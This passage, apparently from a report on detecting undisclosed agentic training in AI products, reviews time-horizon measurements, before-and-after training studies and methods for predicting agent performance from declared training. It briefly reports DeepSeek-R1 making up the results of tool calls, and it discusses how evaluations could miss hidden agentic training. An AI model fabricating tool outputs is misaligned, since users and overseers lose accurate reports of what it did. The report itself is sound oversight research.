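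The paper describes R1's later training in some detail. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers in mathematics, programming and logic, using programs to check them, and for responses that people would find helpful and harmless. The paper lists R1's inability to use tools such as search engines or calculators as a limitation. DeepSeek also reports that it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt takes so long to check, and that R1 therefore improved little on V3 in that area.

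The behaviour METR measured from outside agrees with the training DeepSeek declared for R1. R1 hadn't been taught to use tools, and it made up the results of tool calls. It had also had little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and it was bad at debugging its own code.

The declaration is weaker evidence about V3. It covers V3's pretraining thoroughly, but its only information about post-training is that DeepSeek used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning across various domains. DeepSeek's own service offered function calling for V3, which lets a model request a tool in a fixed format, so V3 had probably received some tool training. METR didn't use function calling because it ran V3 through another company's servers and DeepSeek hadn't specified how the feature worked. DeepSeek reports that it didn't put agent records in the pretraining data on purpose, but an outsider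 can't check that the 14.8 trillion tokens contained none. Some of R1's fine-tuning data came from V3, so the same uncertainty applies to R1 to some extent.

### Had nobody really trained them?

Agentic training of language models began well before 2025. In 2021, OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, to answer questions using a text-based web browser. WebGPT learned to imitate people's browsing and was then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This was agentic training in the full sense, more than a year before GPT-4 came out. By the end of 2022, Meta's BlenderBot and DeepMind's Sparrow had also learned from human examples and feedback when to call a search engine.

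Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any of the WebGPT data went into GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In March 2023 the company announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web and run code. On 13 June it released new versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, fine-tuned to recognise when a function would help and to format the call correctly. Liu and colleagues used these June versions, so the GPT-4 that did well in their tests had already had tool training.

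METR's data allow a rough check on whether this tool training made much difference. The GPT-4 in the table, the March version from before the function-calling release, has a horizon of 5.4 minutes. Three later versions, from November 2023 to April 2024, have horizons of 8.6, 5.4 and 6.6 minutes. The intervals are several minutes wide, so they could hide a modest gain, but a large one would probably show. OpenAI also changed other things between versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of function calling.

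PaLM is the clearest case of a model without agentic training, because it was a plain base model from early 2022, when the web contained hardly any records of language models acting as agents. R1 is the next clearest case, followed by V3. The GPT-4 and Claude models are the weakest cases, because their developers disclosed almost nothing about the training data.

Undisclosed agentic training would make the baseline from these models too high. If GPT-4 was trained on trajectories, its 5.4 minutes overestimates what an untrained model of the same strength can do. Poor elicitation lowers the baseline instead, and its effect can be large. WebArena scores more than doubled as scaffolds improved, and METR thought further work on the scaffold might also raise R1's results. Nobody has measured the size of either error for GPT-4, so the baseline is better treated as a range.

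### How much skill needs no special explanation

The level of agentic skill that can be explained without agentic training has risen with each generation of models. Up to 2022, it was a time horizon of less than a minute, plus multi-step success in simple environments when the prompt contained worked examples. The horizon was about five to ten minutes for models of GPT-4's strength, released in 2023 and the first half of 2024. For the strongest openly available models at the turn of 2025, it was about 20 to 35 minutes, depending on the set of METR tasks used, and the upper end of R1's interval in the later measurements is about 50 minutes.

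These are horizons at a 50% success rate, and the last range required a scaffold that chose among six commands at every step. At an 80% success rate, V3 and R1 managed tasks of only about four minutes. So no model in the record was reliable on half-hour tasks without agentic training, let alone in a bare loop.

The same numbers mean different things for products built on different models. A 30-minute horizon would need an explanation if the model otherwise performs like GPT-4, because it is three to six times what that generation achieved. It would be ordinary for a model as good as V3 at programming and general knowledge.

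A time horizon above 50 minutes does not prove that a model had agentic training. V3's horizon was more than three times that of the original GPT-4, although DeepSeek declared no agentic training. Part of the increase came from the better scaffold, but V3 was also a much stronger model. A base model from late 2026 has more knowledge still, and its training data probably includes far more web text about agents, so it might pass an hour without any deliberate agentic training. Nobody can test this on DeepSeek's newer models, because the company has since started training them on agent tasks.

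Suppose the question-answering product's repair would take a skilled programmer 25 minutes. V3 could probably have made some repairs of that length inside Triframe, so one success isn't surprising. It would be much more surprising, given this record, if the product fixed eight out of ten such bugs in a bare loop and regularly undid its own bad edits, which R1 was poor at even with Triframe's help.

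## Which behaviours change when agent data enters training

A better way to find out which behaviours come from agentic training than comparing different models is to test one model before and after its developer added agent data. Comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3, for example, can't show this because the two models differ in almost everything else. Several groups have published before-and-after tests since late 2025. The results help to show which of the three signs (planning, reliable tool use and recovery from errors) best separates models with agentic training from those without it.

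### Running a base model as an agent

The earliest versions of a model are hard to test because a base model only continues text. An ordinary scaffold gives it instructions and requires replies in a set format, and the model often produces something unusable. Fine-tuning it to follow instructions first would mean testing a different model. Qin and colleagues developed Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation (ASAP), which addresses the problem without changing the weights.

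ASAP presents the task as an unfinished log in which each step has a thought, a command and the command's output. The model writes the next thought and command. The software then stops it, runs the command, adds the real output to the log and lets the model continue, for up to 30 steps. To establish the pattern, the log opens with three steps from an instruction-trained model's attempt at the same task. In these steps, the instruction-trained model usually looks around the repository and may open a relevant file. Qin and colleagues checked that the steps didn't reveal the fix, and used only three because longer excerpts sometimes contained part of the fix.

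The software also rejects a submission if the model hasn't edited any source file, and adds a short hint to edit one. If the model keeps repeating an action, the software suggests trying something else. It gives each hint only once, and the run ends if the model makes the same mistake again.

These details strongly affect the scores. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B solved 33% with the three borrowed steps and 24% without them. The base version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 solved 42% and 28%. The format of the log mattered even more. When the whole log was in JSON, a data format common in tool interfaces, Qwen3.5 solved only 4% and MiMo-V2.5 only 15%. A tester who tried only JSON would have concluded that Qwen3.5 could hardly act as an agent.

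### Before and after the first trajectories

Qin and colleagues used ASAP on nine saved versions of their own 30-billion-parameter model, with eight attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The first training stage used general text, and the second used a higher-quality mixture with questions, answers and instructions. Only the third stage included trajectories.

Over the second stage, the share of valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97%. The model learned to make valid tool calls from data without trajectories, helped by three example steps in the prompt. But only 36% of its runs produced a patch that could be applied to the code, and only 10.15% solved the task.

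By the end of the third stage, the model's success rate was 27.30%, and 64% of its runs produced a usable patch. Valid tool calls stayed about the same. The model edited files more often, ran tests in 66% of runs and got stuck repeating commands much less often. Most of the improvement came in the first two-thirds of the stage. Two further stages of trajectory training raised the success rate only to 30.65%.

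The third stage also increased the length of text the model trained on from 8,000 tokens to 32,000. A log of thirty commands and their outputs can easily exceed 8,000 tokens, so Qin and colleagues had to extend the second-stage model's context beyond its training length. Some of that model's failures may have come from difficulty handling long logs. *GLM-4.5* (2025) and *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) also describe adding agent trajectories during the same phase of training that lengthens the context.

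Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of agent trajectories from that of long documents and ordinary programming data. They midtrained one Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens at a context length of 256,000 tokens, once with trajectories in the mixture and once without, then gave both versions identical fine-tuning. The version with trajectories solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 60.5% for the version without them and 59.7% for a third version that had the fine-tuning but no midtraining. Midtraining on long documents and ordinary programming data therefore added 0.8 points, and including trajectories added another three. Each figure comes from a single training run, and they warn that differences of one or two points may be noise.

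Three points is a small effect, partly because the fine-tuning itself concentrated on agent work. All three versions therefore received agentic training, and the experiment measures the effect of adding more. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) reports a similar result for a 72-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 56.5% to 57.8% when trajectories were included in midtraining and fine-tuning on trajectories followed. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports a larger gain, from 12.4% to 17.7%, for a small model after a whole midtraining phase devoted to agent work. An outsider who sees only the final score has little chance of telling at which stage the agent data entered training.

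The trajectories made a much bigger difference when the scaffold changed. All three Nemotron versions did best in the OpenHands scaffold. In five others, the version with trajectories solved 59% on average and the version without them solved 48%. Singhal and colleagues can't say whether the benefit came from the variety of scaffolds in the trajectories or from the trajectories themselves. Either way, the result supports the suspicion that a model which works well in any reasonable scaffold has had agentic training. But a model that does much worse outside one scaffold may still have had such training, since the version without trajectories had also been fine-tuned for agent work and fell from 60.5% in OpenHands to 48% in the others.

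### Before and after post-training

Qin and colleagues also compared the base versions of Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo-V2.5 with the versions their developers had post-trained.

| Measure on SWE-bench Verified (%) | Qwen3.5 base | Qwen3.5 post-trained | MiMo-V2.5 base | MiMo-V2.5 post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Made a valid edit to source code | 70.0 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
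| Ran tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Explicitly submitted its work | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Ended with an empty patch | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

The base models already ran tests in most of their attempts, but after a failed test they made a valid new edit only about 30% of the time. The post-trained models did so about 60% of the time. The rate doubled in both families, even though post-training changed the two models very differently in other ways. For example, it raised the share of runs with a valid edit by 9 points for Qwen3.5 and by 34 points for MiMo-V2.5.

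Explicit submission rose even more, but it is harder to interpret. To submit, a model has to recognise that it has finished and then issue a particular command. Any model that follows instructions well should be better at issuing the command, with or without agentic training. The base models also had a limit of 30 steps, and their first submission didn't count if they hadn't edited anything. A tester should therefore give more weight to whether a product stops at a sensible point with its work complete than to whether it uses the right command to submit.

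A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the post-trained models ran in the original scaffold, SWE-agent, while the base models ran in the adapted one. Qin and colleagues therefore call the results descriptive. The borrowed steps and hints probably helped the base models, so the differences could be larger in an identical set-up. But a fair set-up would be hard to find, because the base models can't run without that help.

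Post-training also includes much besides agent data. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes the predecessor of MiMo-V2.5, the fine-tuning examples covered conversation, reasoning and programming as well as agent tasks. Reinforcement learning then used 120,000 programming tasks for agents, 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 tasks with other tools, alongside training in mathematics and general reasoning. Agentic training was a large part of post-training, but nobody has measured how much of the improvement in recovery came from it.

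### How clean are the base models?

The table would understate the effect of agentic training if the base models had already had some. The public information on Qwen3.5 is confusing. On the page for the 9-billion-parameter base model, which Qin and colleagues also tested, Qwen describes the model as "pre-trained only" but gives its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". The second description may be left over from the chat model's page. On the model's discussion page, a user asked Qwen whether the base model had received any training in tool use or agentic behaviour.

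The scores themselves suggest that Qwen3.5-35B may have been trained on agent data. It solved 34.2% of the tasks in ASAP, while the base version of Qwen3-30B, an older model of similar size, solved 7.4%. That gap is larger than the improvement Qin and colleagues saw when they added trajectories to their own model's training data. Being recent doesn't guarantee a high score for a base model of this size, since Google's Gemma 4, a 2026 model with 26 billion parameters, solved only 7.1%.

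Qin and colleagues lightly fine-tuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples. Qwen3-30B and Gemma 4 each gained about 12 percentage points, while the two Qwen3.5 models gained about three. The Qwen3.5 models may have gained less because they had already learned much of the fine-tuning material in pretraining. But they could also be better for other reasons, such as more code or longer documents in their pretraining data. The scaffold also changed between the two measurements.

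MiMo looks somewhat less exposed to agent data. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* lists repositories, bug reports, code changes and a small share of synthetic reasoning among the model's pretraining data, but no agent trajectories. Its successor may have had a different mixture. GLM-4.5 was more exposed if its released base version comes from after the phase that added trajectories, yet it solved only 16% in the main test, so agent data in pretraining evidently doesn't guarantee a high score.

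### What reinforcement learning adds to imitation

None of these comparisons separates the effects of imitating trajectories from those of reinforcement learning. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) compared models trained by imitation with versions that also received reinforcement learning, to find out whether the reinforcement learning helped a model get into a good position or act well once it was there. Final scores can't distinguish these effects, because each model's early actions determine the situations it faces later.

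A method called checkpoint handoff lets one model start a task and another finish it. The experiment used the household game ALFWorld because software can restore any position exactly and try every possible move from it. One model played for up to 48 actions. If it reached a position exactly two actions from success, the software copied the position exactly, and each model got two actions to finish the task from a copy. If it never reached such a position, the run counted as a failure.

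Reinforcement learning improved both the model's ability to reach such a position and its ability to finish the task from there. Across 120 runs on tasks in unfamiliar rooms, the imitation-trained model reached such a position 13.3% of the time, and the model with reinforcement learning did so 82.5% of the time. From the same 115 positions, the imitation-trained model finished the task 56.5% of the time and the other model 95.7% of the time. The gap was at least as large on positions that the imitation-trained model had reached itself, so the other model's advantage didn't come just from easier positions that it had reached.

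Multiplying the rate of arrival by the rate of finishing gives the overall success rate for each pairing:

| Model that starts | Imitation-trained model finishes | Model with reinforcement learning finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained model | 5.8% | 12.5% |
| Model with reinforcement learning | 48.3% | 79.2% |

Replacing only the finisher raises success from 5.8% to 12.5%, because the imitation-trained starter rarely gets far enough for the finisher to take over. Replacing only the starter raises success to 48.3%. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips with search tools, a better finisher helped more at 1.5 billion parameters, while a better starter helped more at 7 billion.

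An inspector can learn more from the failures than from the scores. In 102 of the 104 runs where the imitation-trained model never came close to succeeding, it got stuck repeating actions that changed nothing. Neither model failed any run because it lost the required format. The imitation-trained model's failures therefore resemble those of Qin and colleagues' second-stage model, which made valid calls without solving tasks.

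The looping model had received agentic training, so poor recovery doesn't rule out such training. Imitation doesn't always cause poor recovery either. MiMo-V2.5's predecessor solved 67.8% of SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning, and 73.4% after a later phase that drew on specialist models trained with reinforcement learning. Its fine-tuning examples came from Xiaomi's own specialist models, so imitation may have passed on skills that another model had learned through reward. Liu and Qian tested only small Qwen models on two benchmarks, and the size of the gaps they found may not carry over to larger systems.

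In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared single actions by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. They put both versions in identical situations and scored 16 possible next actions from each. They used a programming task over several turns and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid of ice without falling into a hole. Across ordinary situations, the trained version chose the better action slightly less than half the time.

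The result reversed when Zhu and colleagues planted an error in the previous step. The trained version then chose better than the original model in 67.3% of the programming situations and 65.7% of the FrozenLake ones. It was also more likely to complete the task afterwards, succeeding 38.5% of the time in programming, compared with 22.9% for the original. Its choices were no better than the original's early in a run, but they became better by comparison as the run went on. That fits Liu and Qian's finding that reinforcement learning helped when models started from identical positions, since all of those positions were two actions from the end.

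These effects appear only if the test allows enough turns. With eight attempts per programming task and the full ten turns, the trained version solved 59.0% of tasks and the original solved 48.3%. With a quarter of the turns, the trained version solved only 29.2%, against 34.0% for the original. A tester who cuts runs short to save money could therefore miss the training. Developers can also remove this pattern without meaning to hide anything. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training, the resulting model beat the original at every limit.

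### Ranking the three signs

Recovery is the most useful of the three signs. Base and post-trained models differed in recovery in the same way across two families, and a planted error revealed training that ordinary steps did not. Finishing is nearly as useful, as long as the tester judges whether the work is complete. Neither sign is unique to agentic training. Reasoning training may also teach a model to check and revise its work, and good instruction-following helps it stop when it should.

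Planning, measured by success on long tasks, improves with agent data but also with the strength of the underlying model, so a tester can interpret a score only by comparing it with the one predicted from the declared training. Reading the records of the runs also helps, because steady progress over forty steps is better evidence of agent training than the same score reached through a few lucky short runs.

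Reliable tool calls are the weakest sign of hidden agentic training. A model can learn them from ordinary instruction data and a few examples in the prompt, and tool training that the developer has declared would also explain them. Unreliable calls are slightly more informative, but only if the product fails in several formats, because even capable base models did badly with JSON.

Recovery is also practical to measure. With fifty failed tests from different tasks, the uncertainty in a re-edit rate is about seven percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish 30% from 60%. However, those two rates come from only two model families on one benchmark. We can't yet calculate a likelihood ratio from them, because that would require the same measurement on many models with known training. A product that scores 45% would also be difficult to place.

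## Predicting agentic performance from a declared training run

Strong agentic performance suggests hidden training only if it exceeds what the declared training should have produced. This excess, the capability gap, is the measured performance minus the performance predicted from the declared training. Measuring a product takes weeks of careful work, but the prediction is harder to get right. Researchers developed nearly all the available prediction methods for other purposes, such as choosing a base model or saving money on tests.

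### What a declaration has to contain

The company with the question-answering product declared training on conversation, written problems and looking things up with a search engine. It did not say how much of each it used, so nobody could predict from the declaration how long a task the product should manage.

A usable declaration would break down computing power by training stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It would show what types of data each stage used and whether any contained records of actions and their results. For reinforcement learning, it would list the tasks, how the developer scored them and how many turns each attempt allowed, so that a reader could tell reasoning training from agentic training. It would also list the tools the model could use during training and any teacher models, meaning models whose outputs the developer trained it on.

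Some developers publish much of this, as Xiaomi did for MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek did for R1. Many others publish far less.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, what the model is designed to optimise, the type and origin of the data, and the computing power used. This covers most of what a prediction needs, but the Act doesn't specifically ask for computing power by stage or a list of reward tasks. Developers must give the documentation to the authorities on request but needn't publish it. They must publish a summary of their training data, and the official template for it covers post-training and asks about synthetic data. An EU official who requested the full documentation could therefore attempt a prediction that an outside tester could not.

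### Predicting from computing power

The simplest method uses only the amount of computation in the training run. For pretraining, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The smallest Llama 2 model, from Meta, has 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so C is about 8.4 × 10^22. Within a family of models that share a design and training recipe, the error rate E on a test roughly follows

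σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β log C + α

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and α and β are constants fitted to that family.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that the logarithm of training computation explained over 90% of the variation in general capability within each model family. It predicted capability much less well across families, because developers differ in how much capability they get from the same computation. A tester who has only one product and its declaration doesn't know α and β, the constants that relate computation to capability for that developer.

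Changes in training have further weakened the link between training computation and skill. Post-training nearly doubled MiMo-V2.5's score on SWE-bench Verified. That post-training included reinforcement learning, and it is hard to predict how much skill a given amount of reinforcement learning computation will produce. Much of the computation goes into generating attempts at tasks, and the model learns little from a task if its attempts all succeed or all fail.

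The choice of data matters too. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) gave base models questions drawn from agents' work. GLM-4.5-Air averaged 41.9% on the software questions and Llama 4 Scout averaged 34.9%, although Scout uses more parameters per token (17 billion versus 12 billion). Qin and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to whether the developer chose pretraining data with agents in mind. The comparison was not controlled, but ranking the two models by size alone would have put them in the wrong order.

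### Predicting from other test scores

Ruan and colleagues replaced computation with results from ordinary tests. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first, a kind of general ability, for nearly 80%. If S is a model's position on the three combinations, its predicted score on a new test is

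score ≈ σ(β·S + α)

with weights β and a constant α fitted to other models.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" tests this method on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, using chat models instead of base models. The weights on each model's benchmark scores were fitted to the weaker 90% of models and then used to predict the rest. The predictions for GPT-4 on both collections and for Claude 2 on AgentBench were close to the measured scores, although the models used for fitting scored more than ten points lower. Programming skill had a large weight for both collections.

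The fit was tested on only three held-out scores from two models. It is still relevant because it used models from 2023 or earlier, when agentic training was much rarer, so it roughly predicts how well a model with given general abilities would perform agentic tasks without such training. But the most capable model it used was GPT-4, so applying it to a product from 2026 means extrapolating a long way.

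A more current method borrows from the statistics of school exams. Item response theory gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Epoch AI, a research group, applies the idea to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The model behind it has roughly the form

score = σ(a(c − d))

where c is the capability of the AI model, d is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch fits all of these together, then scales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, and a model needs results on at least four.

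When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon. GPT-5 scored 150 and had a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes, so a product that scores 140 should have a horizon a quarter as long, or about 54 minutes. This estimate is rough because GPT-5's horizon is itself highly uncertain and the relationship may have changed since the launch.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, used item response theory to separate the model from its scaffold. In their formula, the probability that a model succeeds on a task is

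p = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

If the first two terms exactly offset the difficulty, the chance is 50%. A scaffold with one more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, whichever model it runs.

The formula was tested on combinations of model and scaffold that were absent from the data used to fit it. The score is the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The formula scored 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.852 for a prediction that used only how often other agents had solved each task. Its best score on a benchmark left out of the fit entirely was 0.743.

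The formula can't make predictions for a model missing from the data. It estimates a model's ability from that model's own agentic runs, which already reflect any hidden training. A tester can use it to estimate how much of a score came from the scaffold. Ge and colleagues warn that adding the two abilities may stop working as developers train models alongside particular scaffolds. Nemotron models did much better in OpenHands than in five other scaffolds, which suggests that this is already happening.

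### Predicting from selected questions

Whole benchmarks contain many questions that reveal little about agents. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, looked for the individual questions that reveal most. They started with 19 non-agentic benchmarks, covering such things as following instructions, planning, single tool calls and visual puzzles, and the results of 14 models on them. For each of four agentic benchmarks, they chose 100 questions and fitted a weighted sum

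ŷ = w·x

where x is the model's results on the chosen questions, w is the fitted weights and ŷ is its predicted agent score. They chose some questions because the models' results on them rose and fell with agent scores, and others because they also captured broad differences between the models.

To test the method, they left out one model at a time, used the other 13 to choose the questions and fit the weights, and predicted the performance of the one left out.

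| Agentic benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that require web research) | 5.77 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (software problems with images) | 2.23 | 0.89 |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose a bug) | 5.12 | 0.89 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the predictions put the models in exactly the right order, and 0 means the predicted and actual orders are unrelated. SWE-bench Verified had the smallest error but the lowest correlation, which can happen when the models' true scores are close together. In that case, guessing the average score for every model might have done nearly as well. The correlation fell to 0.39 when Song and colleagues left out a step that accounts for noise in the agent scores.

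With an error of two to six points, the effect of most agentic training would be detectable. MiMo-V2.5 gained 36 points from post-training and Qwen3.5 gained 15. But the questions used for prediction need not be directly related to agentic work. Most of the questions chosen for SWE-bench Verified, where the model repairs code and sees no images, came from tests of visual understanding. Song and colleagues explain that those questions separate the leading models best. A question may predict agentic performance only because developers who are good at images are also good at training agents, and a company that trains its model only on tool use might not fit that pattern.

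### Probing the base model

Another approach is to test the base model before post-training. Most base models can't run in an ordinary agent scaffold, so researchers turn pieces of agents' work into questions that a base model can answer. Qin, Xi and colleagues put together about 6,000 such questions on software engineering and web research. In one type, the model reads the first steps of a successful attempt and picks the best next step from several options. They tested 14 base models, and the scores agreed well with the post-trained versions' later results on SWE-bench Verified.

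*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with ten newer pairs of base and post-trained models. Scores on the software questions had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on SWE-bench Verified. The paper also audited 1,682 of those questions and judged 43% faulty, because the official answer was wrong or another answer was just as good. In the error-handling category, 91% were faulty, yet scores still had a correlation of 0.87 with later agent performance. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a test measures the skill it is named after.

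The researchers' own method starts from successful attempts by strong agents such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. They replay each attempt and run the task's tests after changes to the code. The decisive step is the first one after which the tests pass, and its action is a known correct answer. The base model reads everything before the decisive step and is then tested with three probes.

One probe calculates how probable the base model considers the correct action:

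BPB = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p(token)

B is the length of the action in bytes, and p is the probability the model gives each token after reading all the earlier ones. The result is in bits per byte, and a lower figure means the model gave the action a higher probability for its length. In another probe, the model must pick the correct action from four options, three of which failed the tests. In the last, the model takes over from the decisive step up to 32 times, and the probe records whether any attempt passes the tests.

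The table compares these probes with other tests on the same ten pairs. The table's probes use attempts from DeepSWE, a separate set of software tasks. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

| Test of the base model | Correlation with SWE-bench Verified | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (write a short function) | −0.37 | −0.39 |
| MBPP (write a short program) | 0.15 | 0.09 |
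| CRUXEval-O (predict a program's output) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| RepoBench (complete code using other files) | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| APTBench software questions | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Choice between four actions | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Up to 32 attempts from the decisive step | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Bits per byte at the decisive step | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Yu and colleagues treat these figures as indicative, because there are only ten models and no confidence intervals. The probes also rank models without giving an error in percentage points, so they can't yet be used to calculate a capability gap. In a separate comparison, three base models answered 33.4%, 34.4% and 36.2% of the four-option questions correctly, while their post-trained versions scored between 38.8% and 69.2%. Nobody could use these results to predict a fourth model's post-trained score with much confidence.

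Access is also a practical obstacle. Few companies release the base model behind a product, and the bits-per-byte probe also requires the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed text. An inspector with legal powers could ask for both. A tester with an ordinary account could ask the finished product the four-option questions, but the results would also reflect post-training.

### Why the correlations disagree

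Published evidence on whether general ability predicts agentic skill seems contradictory. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds as between benchmarks of the same kind. The median correlation between Epoch's capabilities index and the individual benchmarks was 0.90. However, Qin, Xi and colleagues found mostly weak or negative correlations between general tests and agent tests across 12 models. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

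One likely reason is the range of models. Epoch's data for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. The models in the *APTBench* comparison were close contemporaries. A standard formula in statistics gives the expected effect. If the correlation is r in a broad group, and the spread of test scores in a narrower group is a fraction u of the spread in the broad one, the correlation in the narrower group is about

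r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.9 and u is one fifth, r′ is 0.38. The same relationship can therefore produce a strong correlation in Epoch's data and a weak one among the leading models of a single year.

A narrower range can't be the full explanation, because it weakens a correlation without making it negative. Chance may account for some of the negative results. With ten models and no real relationship, rank correlations typically vary by about 0.33 either side of zero, so HumanEval's −0.39 is unremarkable. What a benchmark tests also seems to matter. Yu and colleagues point out that scores on MBPP and RepoBench were both bunched together. RepoBench's scores covered ten points and MBPP's covered nineteen, yet RepoBench's rank correlation was 0.83 and MBPP's was 0.09. RepoBench requires a model to use code from several files, which is closer to an agent's work in a repository.

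Different post-training is another possible explanation. Epoch compares scores of the same released models, whereas Qin, Xi and colleagues compared base models' scores on general tests with their post-trained versions' scores on agent tests. Developers add very different amounts of agentic training between those two stages, which could change how the models rank. Yu and colleagues checked this by giving three base models identical fine-tuning. The models scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%, the same order as their developers' own versions. The ten-model results also count against post-training differences as the main cause, because no test of the base models could have predicted the final order with a rank correlation of 0.96 if those differences had largely decided it.

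That 0.96 may partly reflect agentic training that has already happened. A base model that saw many agent trajectories in midtraining should predict an agent's next action better, and developers who include such trajectories probably also do a lot of agentic post-training. The probe doesn't seem to depend on familiarity with the format of tool calls, because its predictions improved when Yu and colleagues left the formatting out of the score, but familiarity with how agents work through a problem would be harder to remove.

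The relevant comparison for a tester is between a suspect product and others of its own time. Within that group, knowledge scores and short programming tests would predict agentic performance poorly, and tests that involve whole repositories would predict it better.

### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

Forecasts of agent scores provide another check, since they extend a known trend to models that don't exist yet. Early in 2025, researchers tried six methods of forecasting the best agents' scores. Some predicted the scores directly from release date or computing power. Others first predicted a general measure, such as Ruan and colleagues' first principal component of test scores, and used that to predict the agent score. The researchers forecast that in early 2026, agents would score 55% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 85% with a lot.

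Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a best score of 81% at the end of 2025, close to the higher forecast. *AI in 2025* reports 74% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 late in the year. If those runs used a simple scaffold, the lower forecast was 19 points too low. Agentic training spread quickly in 2025, and a trend fitted to older models would have missed its effect, but better base models and scaffolds could have caused the same error.

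Other forecasts have been both too low and too high. Epoch reports that the median survey forecast for Cybench, a set of computer security tasks, was 62%, while the actual result was 82%. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, which the best agents still hadn't reached by the end of the year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from the scenario's publisher, the AI Futures Project, calls progress on that benchmark surprisingly slow. These forecasts were off by up to 20 points in a year when leading developers trained agents openly. If a product beats an extrapolated trend by 15 points, the gap could easily be another forecasting error.

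### When the prediction already includes agentic training

All the recent methods share a circularity that tends to hide the training a tester is looking for. One source is the use of agentic benchmarks in the predictor. Epoch's general index, for example, includes software engineering benchmarks, so hidden agentic training can raise both a product's index and the performance predicted from it.

Suppose hidden training has given the product at 140 on the index the same horizon as GPT-5. Its non-agentic scores put it at 140, but its agentic scores put it at 150. If agentic benchmarks make up a quarter of its results and every benchmark counts equally, its index is 142.5 and its predicted horizon is 76 minutes instead of 54. Its measured horizon is then 2.8 times the prediction instead of four times. If half of its results are agentic, the ratio falls to two. A tester can avoid underestimating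 the gap in this way by leaving agentic benchmarks out of the calculation.

The other source is harder to remove because it comes from the models used to fit the predictor. Song and colleagues' 14 models include GPT-5.2 Codex and Qwen3 Coder, made for programming agents, and Kimi K2, whose developer presents it as an agentic model. Yu and colleagues' probes predict how base models perform after the agentic training their developers chose to give them. These methods therefore estimate how well a model with certain abilities would act after typical agentic training. An honest tool company's product should score below that prediction, while a hidden agent should roughly match it. A tester who expected hidden training to produce a positive gap would find a gap near zero and wrongly clear the hidden agent.

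Song and colleagues warn that their predictions may be less accurate for models trained substantially differently from those in the fit, as a product made with no agentic training would be. Fitting a predictor only to models without agentic training would solve this problem in principle. The best-documented candidates are PaLM, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and even V3's post-training is partly unknown. Three models are too few to fit any of these formulas, and they are much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

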